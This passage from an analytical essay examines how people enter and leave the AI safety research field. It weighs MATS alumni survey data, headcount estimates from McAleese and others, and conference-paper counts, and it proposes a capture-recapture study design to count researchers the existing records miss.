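One person in 72 is too few to give a reliable rate. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 7.5%. Alumni who had gone into capabilities work may also have been less willing to report it to a safety programme. The published results of MATS's 2025 survey have a column for frontier labs but none for capabilities work, so they can't be used to update the figure.

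In the comments on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a reader asked how many alumni worked for the companies "creating the risks". Clay estimated roughly 4.5%, or around 30 people, counting everyone at a frontier lab who was not explicitly on a safety team. This count would include a lab's policy researcher or security engineer but leave out someone who makes models more powerful at a small startup. The difference between this figure and the lower estimate of 1.4% could come entirely from who is counted, so it isn't evidence that more alumni are moving into capabilities work.

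Kidd rejects a clean division between safety and capabilities work. "All safety work is capabilities work", he told The Cognitive Revolution. Using the common comparison of capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering, he argues that better steering makes more people want to board, which gives companies a reason to build a faster engine. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also made language models far more useful. Leike, a prominent safety researcher, prototyped the method at DeepMind and later worked on ChatGPT. If jobs are classified by their effects, part of his career would count as capabilities work.

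Kidd was unsure whether that technique had sped up AI unnecessarily, since he thought someone else would soon have developed it. He could imagine safety research having no effect on capabilities only if it were done in a secret lab with enormous resources and completely loyal staff.

His argument works well against a definition based on effects, but less well against one based on a job's main aim. An engineer whose job is to make a model stronger has a different aim from a researcher trying to catch it deceiving people, even if the researcher's results also improve the product. In practice, though, outsiders can't always see the aim. The MATS alumnus who was about to join an Anthropic safety team also hoped to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab, and an engineer on a pretraining team could likewise be preparing for safety work.

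People who think the labs are the danger might count every job there, including those on safety teams. Clay has not published that figure. But if he is right that about 80% of alumni are still in AI safety, and that most of those work for nonprofits, then fewer than 40% of alumni have safety jobs at labs, universities, government and other employers combined. Even if all of those jobs were at labs, adding the 4.5% would put the labs' share of alumni below about 45%.

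## Who the records leave out

Most of the evidence on how people enter AI safety comes from people the field's institutions already knew. AE Studio found its respondents through LessWrong, MATS surveyed its own alumni, and the field's largest funder invited people its advisers had suggested. These samples could misrepresent the field if they miss many researchers who entered differently. Estimates of the field's size range from about 1,100 people, counting staff at safety organisations, to nearly 10,000, counting people who have written safety papers.

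### Counting by organisation

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) contains the most detailed count of the field's workforce. He estimates the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls each organisation's number "an intuitive guess".

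In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents. Some of the increase since then comes from a longer list of organisations. The 2022 estimate also included about 80 people he found by going through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. They included independent researchers, academics and programme participants. The 2025 list has no such group, so it omits most people living on a grant.

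A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years always went up when he revised them, and inferred that the true technical total might be 50–100% higher than his current estimate, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the increase. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations grew steadily after their founding, but in 2025 he assumed that they had always been their current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. The pattern of revisions is therefore weak evidence of an undercount, though there are better reasons to suspect one.

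The non-technical total is a poor estimate of the number of policy researchers. In McAleese's table, 161 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations labelled "research", 223 at "governance" organisations and 79 at "advocacy" organisations. The governance group includes GovAI, which does research, but also the European AI Office, a regulator.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at the 21% a year McAleese estimated, and non-technical staff at about 30%, the total would now be about 1,400. Ryan Kidd's estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 is well above that.

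Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff in 2026, but only at AI companies. Her estimate was about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 technical staff six months earlier. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two probably defined safety work differently. Mentat points out that the column's measure is undefined. Replacing McAleese's 85 technical staff at the three largest labs with Olson's estimate would raise his technical total to about 890.

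### Counting by paper

Searching papers can find researchers regardless of how their employers describe themselves. One dataset covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes: safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety, then assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects, such as interpretability, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

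In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. A deliberately generous first pass kept 3,172 papers, and a stricter second pass confirmed 2,182 of them as safety papers. When a model from a different family repeated part of the work, the two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions about whether to keep a paper and on 85% of second-pass decisions.

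| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%) | Not covered |

The two projects found similar shares, but both relied mainly on DeepSeek models, so they could have made the same mistakes. The rise since 2023 is too steep for small classification errors to explain.

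Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also counted authors. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences. In this collection, 9,634 authors had only safety papers, about 16 times McAleese's technical total, but only 1,233 of them (13%) had more than one. The collection leaves out papers on every other subject, so someone with 40 papers on image recognition and one on safety would count as a safety-only author. Most of the 9,634 probably don't work mainly on safety.

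Conference papers also miss people who work on safety full time. McAleese lists 100 FTEs at three organisations that evaluate AI models: METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They make up about a sixth of his technical total. Yet of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, only 11 were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and another 28 were about governance and policy. Much of this work appears in reports, preprints and blog posts, which none of the three datasets covers.

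The people who publish safety research and the staff of safety organisations are therefore different groups, and the share of authors who belong to both seems to be shrinking. The team behind the three-conference dataset searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, programmes and funders. They found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026 (16%). They think they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the trend. Most of the recent growth in published safety research comes from people outside the organisations that produced most of the career records.

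### The missing groups

McAleese's technical list includes about 130 people in 15 university groups. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had actually counted people at AI safety organisations, and that other researchers focus almost entirely on safety without using the label. McAleese largely agreed. Many of the researchers left out probably came from neighbouring subjects. For example, someone who studied attacks on image classifiers can use much the same skills to study attacks on chatbots. Omitting these researchers makes this route look rarer than it is, and makes programmes and the community look more important. Some of their doctoral students may fit none of the three accounts, because a student whose supervisor suggests a safety topic has neither joined a programme nor changed careers.

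Engineers who move to safety teams within a lab are also hard to find in the records. McAleese estimated lab staff partly from published research, and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. An engineer who makes a product refuse dangerous requests may never publish anything. If 373 is closer to the truth than 85, nearly 300 people are missing, equal to almost half of McAleese's technical total. Their absence would again weaken the sideways account, though by less if many of them build products rather than do research.

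Only one group on McAleese's technical list is clearly in China, a Peking University team with 10 FTEs, or under 2% of the total. One reader suggested looking for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes. The conference datasets should include many researchers in China, but a count of papers can't show how researchers came to the subject. Surveys that recruited through LessWrong or effective altruism probably reached few of them. Their absence exaggerates the community account more than any other, at least the version centred on those two movements, because a student group in Beijing could have the same influence as one in Oxford.

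The records can also miss programmes outside the best-known circles. Silva, based in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on a research fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. That programme isn't among the nine whose fellows Christopher Clay looked up on LinkedIn, so his data would miss its fellows unless they had also joined one of the nine. Such gaps leave out evidence that would support the staged account.

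Government staff appear on McAleese's list but hardly at all in the career data. He counts 75 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American institute, together about 12% of the field, though some of these staff write or enforce rules and do no research. Some probably moved from other parts of government, so leaving them out would undercount sideways moves into policy. Others came through programmes such as Talos. Without their career histories, it's hard to tell which route is undercounted more.

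People who leave the field usually disappear from the records unless they leave publicly. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, warning of risks, but a junior researcher whose grant runs out won't make the news. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a group at New York University all closed in 2024. Together they had about 25 full-time-equivalent staff, and McAleese's list doesn't record where those people went.

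Records that omit people who left the field can distort comparisons between entry routes. Suppose 100 people enter through programmes and 100 from other careers, and 20 of the programme entrants and 40 of the career changers later leave. A survey of current staff would include 80 programme entrants and 60 career changers, so programmes would seem to account for 57% of entrants when the true share was 50%. Career changers may well leave more often because they have an old profession to return to, but young people on short grants may also leave more often, so the direction of the error is unknown.

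The records leave out people who never got in, which makes every route look easier than it is. They also leave out the rejections of people who later entered another way. An engineer might apply to MATS three times, be rejected each time and then get a safety job at a frontier lab. Their CV would look like a clear case of sideways entry, although they had tried the staged route and may have learned a lot from applying. Missing rejections make sideways entry look more common than it is, while missing academics and lab engineers make it look rarer.

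### A better study

A fairer test of the three accounts would need a list of researchers that doesn't depend on how they entered the field. The first difficulty is deciding who belongs on it. ETO, a project that tracks AI research, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and wrote its own with analysts from the think tank CSET. Analysts labeled articles using drafts of the definition, refined it over several rounds, and then built a classifier from their labels. A study of careers could use the same method and report its results under both a narrow and a broad definition.

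The study would then combine a list of people who have written safety papers, including preprints and reports, with a list of staff at safety organisations, labs and government institutes. It would need to check that safety is each person's main work, which would remove most one-time authors. Asking known researchers to suggest names would be a poor substitute, because they would tend to name people they already work with. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of the collaborations involving safety-only authors were with other safety-only authors.

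The overlap between the lists can also give an estimate of how many people are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both

With invented figures of 1,200 authors, 1,000 staff and 300 people on both lists, the estimated total is 4,000. The two lists together contain 1,900 people, so about 2,100 would be on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If staff of safety organisations publish more than other safety researchers do, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Policy and government staff seldom publish at conferences, so including them would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. It would be better to estimate those groups separately.

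The study would draw a random sample from the combined list, with enough people from each type of employer and from outside the English-speaking world. About 400 complete histories would put most percentages within five points of the true value. If these were split evenly among four kinds of employer, the margin for each would be about ten points. The 400 histories would cost $80,000 at the $200 each that Open Philanthropy paid in 2020, though strangers would probably be less willing to reply than the people it invited. The study could use public CVs to check whether those who refused had different backgrounds.

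Interviewers would ask for the dates when someone first heard the arguments about AI risk, took each course or programme, made each application and started each job. They would need to ask explicitly about rejections, breaks and programmes left off the CV. Interviewing in Mandarin and other languages would matter as much as having a good list of researchers, because a researcher in Beijing may not answer a long questionnaire in English.

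To include people who left the field, the study could start from old records, such as archived staff pages and safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and trace everyone named in them to the present. Programmes could also look up a random sample of rejected applicants three years later. MATS made no offer to about 2,080 of its applicants for summer 2026. If 10% of them found safety research jobs by another route, that would be about 200 people, more than the 120 it offered places to.

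The study should also set its tests before collecting any data. Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would contradict each of their expectations, and the study could do the same for the three accounts of entry. The staged account might fail if fewer than half of recent entrants had completed a mentored programme before their first safety job. The sideways account might fail if few had worked or trained in another field first. The community account might fail if most had less than a year of contact with the ideas before their first programme or job. These cut-offs are partly arbitrary, so proponents of each account should agree to them before anyone sees the results.
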